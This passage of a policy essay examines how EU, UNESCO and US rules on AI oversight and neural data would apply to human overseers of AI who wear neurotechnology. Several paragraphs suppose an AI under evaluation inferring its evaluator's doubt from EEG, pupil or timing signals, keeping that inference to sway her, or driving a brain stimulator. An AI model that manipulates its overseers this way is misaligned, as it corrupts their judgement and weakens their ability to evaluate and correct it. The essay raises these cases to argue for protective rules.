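The decoder could be subject to the Act even when the AI under evaluation is not, because an employer may already have put the decoder into service. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, by Elizalde Carranza, examines how several of the Act's bans might apply to neurotechnology, including Article 5(1)(f), which bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An EU company that decoded its raters' disgust or amusement, as Byrnes suggested, might break this rule. The company could argue that it was doing so for safety, but it is unclear whether the exception covers the safety of the AI that the raters are evaluating.

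*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Overseers must be able to detect problems, override the system and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Awareness might not protect an overseer with a neural interface, since it did not help participants in the face experiment tell how the training had changed their preferences.

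Article 14 also sets a precedent for the second verdict. Before an organisation acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two people must verify it separately, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The rule does not require either person to be free of the system's influence.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. Article 14 will apply to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

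### UNESCO and the United States

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or profile their staff. This is relevant to an overseer whose employer records her brain activity, but the recommendation is not legally binding.

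In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that can connect to the internet. Companies that apply to sell one must plan how to find and fix its security weaknesses, provide updates and list its software components. These duties could make an implant harder to attack. However, they do not apply to companies seeking permission to run a trial, so they do not yet cover investigational implants such as Neuralink's. They also do not cover headsets that are not medical devices, and they would not stop an AI that received an overseer's signals as part of its normal work from misusing them.

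Other laws protect neural data. By November 2025, Chile and four US states had given protected status to direct recordings of nerve activity, according to Scientific American. The state laws differ in whom they protect. California's privacy law covers employees, while Colorado's excludes people acting in an employment context. In September 2025, three US senators introduced a bill that would require the Federal Trade Commission to review how the law should protect neural data.

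Farahany and the neuroethicist Marcello Ienca fear that laws about raw recordings are too narrow, because companies can combine neural data with other information and sell or use what they infer. For an overseer, the inference could be more dangerous than the recording. A developer might delete her EEG recordings but let the AI keep the inference that a certain phrase reduces her doubt.

These US laws, the UNESCO recommendation and the EU AI Act do not specifically address an AI that influences its own evaluator. They protect the evaluator as a consumer, patient, employee or user, and if they also help keep her verdict independent, they do so only incidentally.

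### Whether neurotechnology needs its own law

The Open Knowledge Foundation argued in July 2026 against dedicated neurotechnology legislation. It pointed out that other technologies can also draw biased inferences or alter mental states, and that industry lobbyists can manipulate specialised laws. In its view, competition law, consumer protection and technical standards have often prevented harm more effectively. It preferred to regulate attempts to infer mental states, whatever data they use, because a law about "neural data" would miss inferences from other sources.

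This argument applies well to oversight. An AI could estimate an overseer's doubt from her EEG, her pupils or the time she takes to answer. A law about neural data would cover only the EEG, and developers could avoid it by using a camera to track her pupils. A general rule could prohibit giving an AI under evaluation any measurement of its evaluator's mental state, both during development and after release. Legislators would need to word the rule carefully, because an ordinary typed rating also reveals what an evaluator thinks.

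Stimulation is harder to cover with a general rule, because a screen cannot apply current to the brain. Medical device law regulates implanted stimulators, but regulators approve them for their effects on patients' health and would not normally ask whether they bias someone's judgment of an AI. A specific rule could forbid an AI under evaluation from controlling any device that stimulates its evaluator.

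The Foundation itself makes exceptions for particular uses of BCIs. It wants governments to ban cognitive monitoring at work in advance, along with BCI use in prisons and schools, especially where people cannot meaningfully opt out. Depending on its wording, such a ban could prevent companies from employing linked overseers at all. It could also hinder experiments on whether a link harms their judgement, unless it allowed research with volunteers who could withdraw without losing their jobs.
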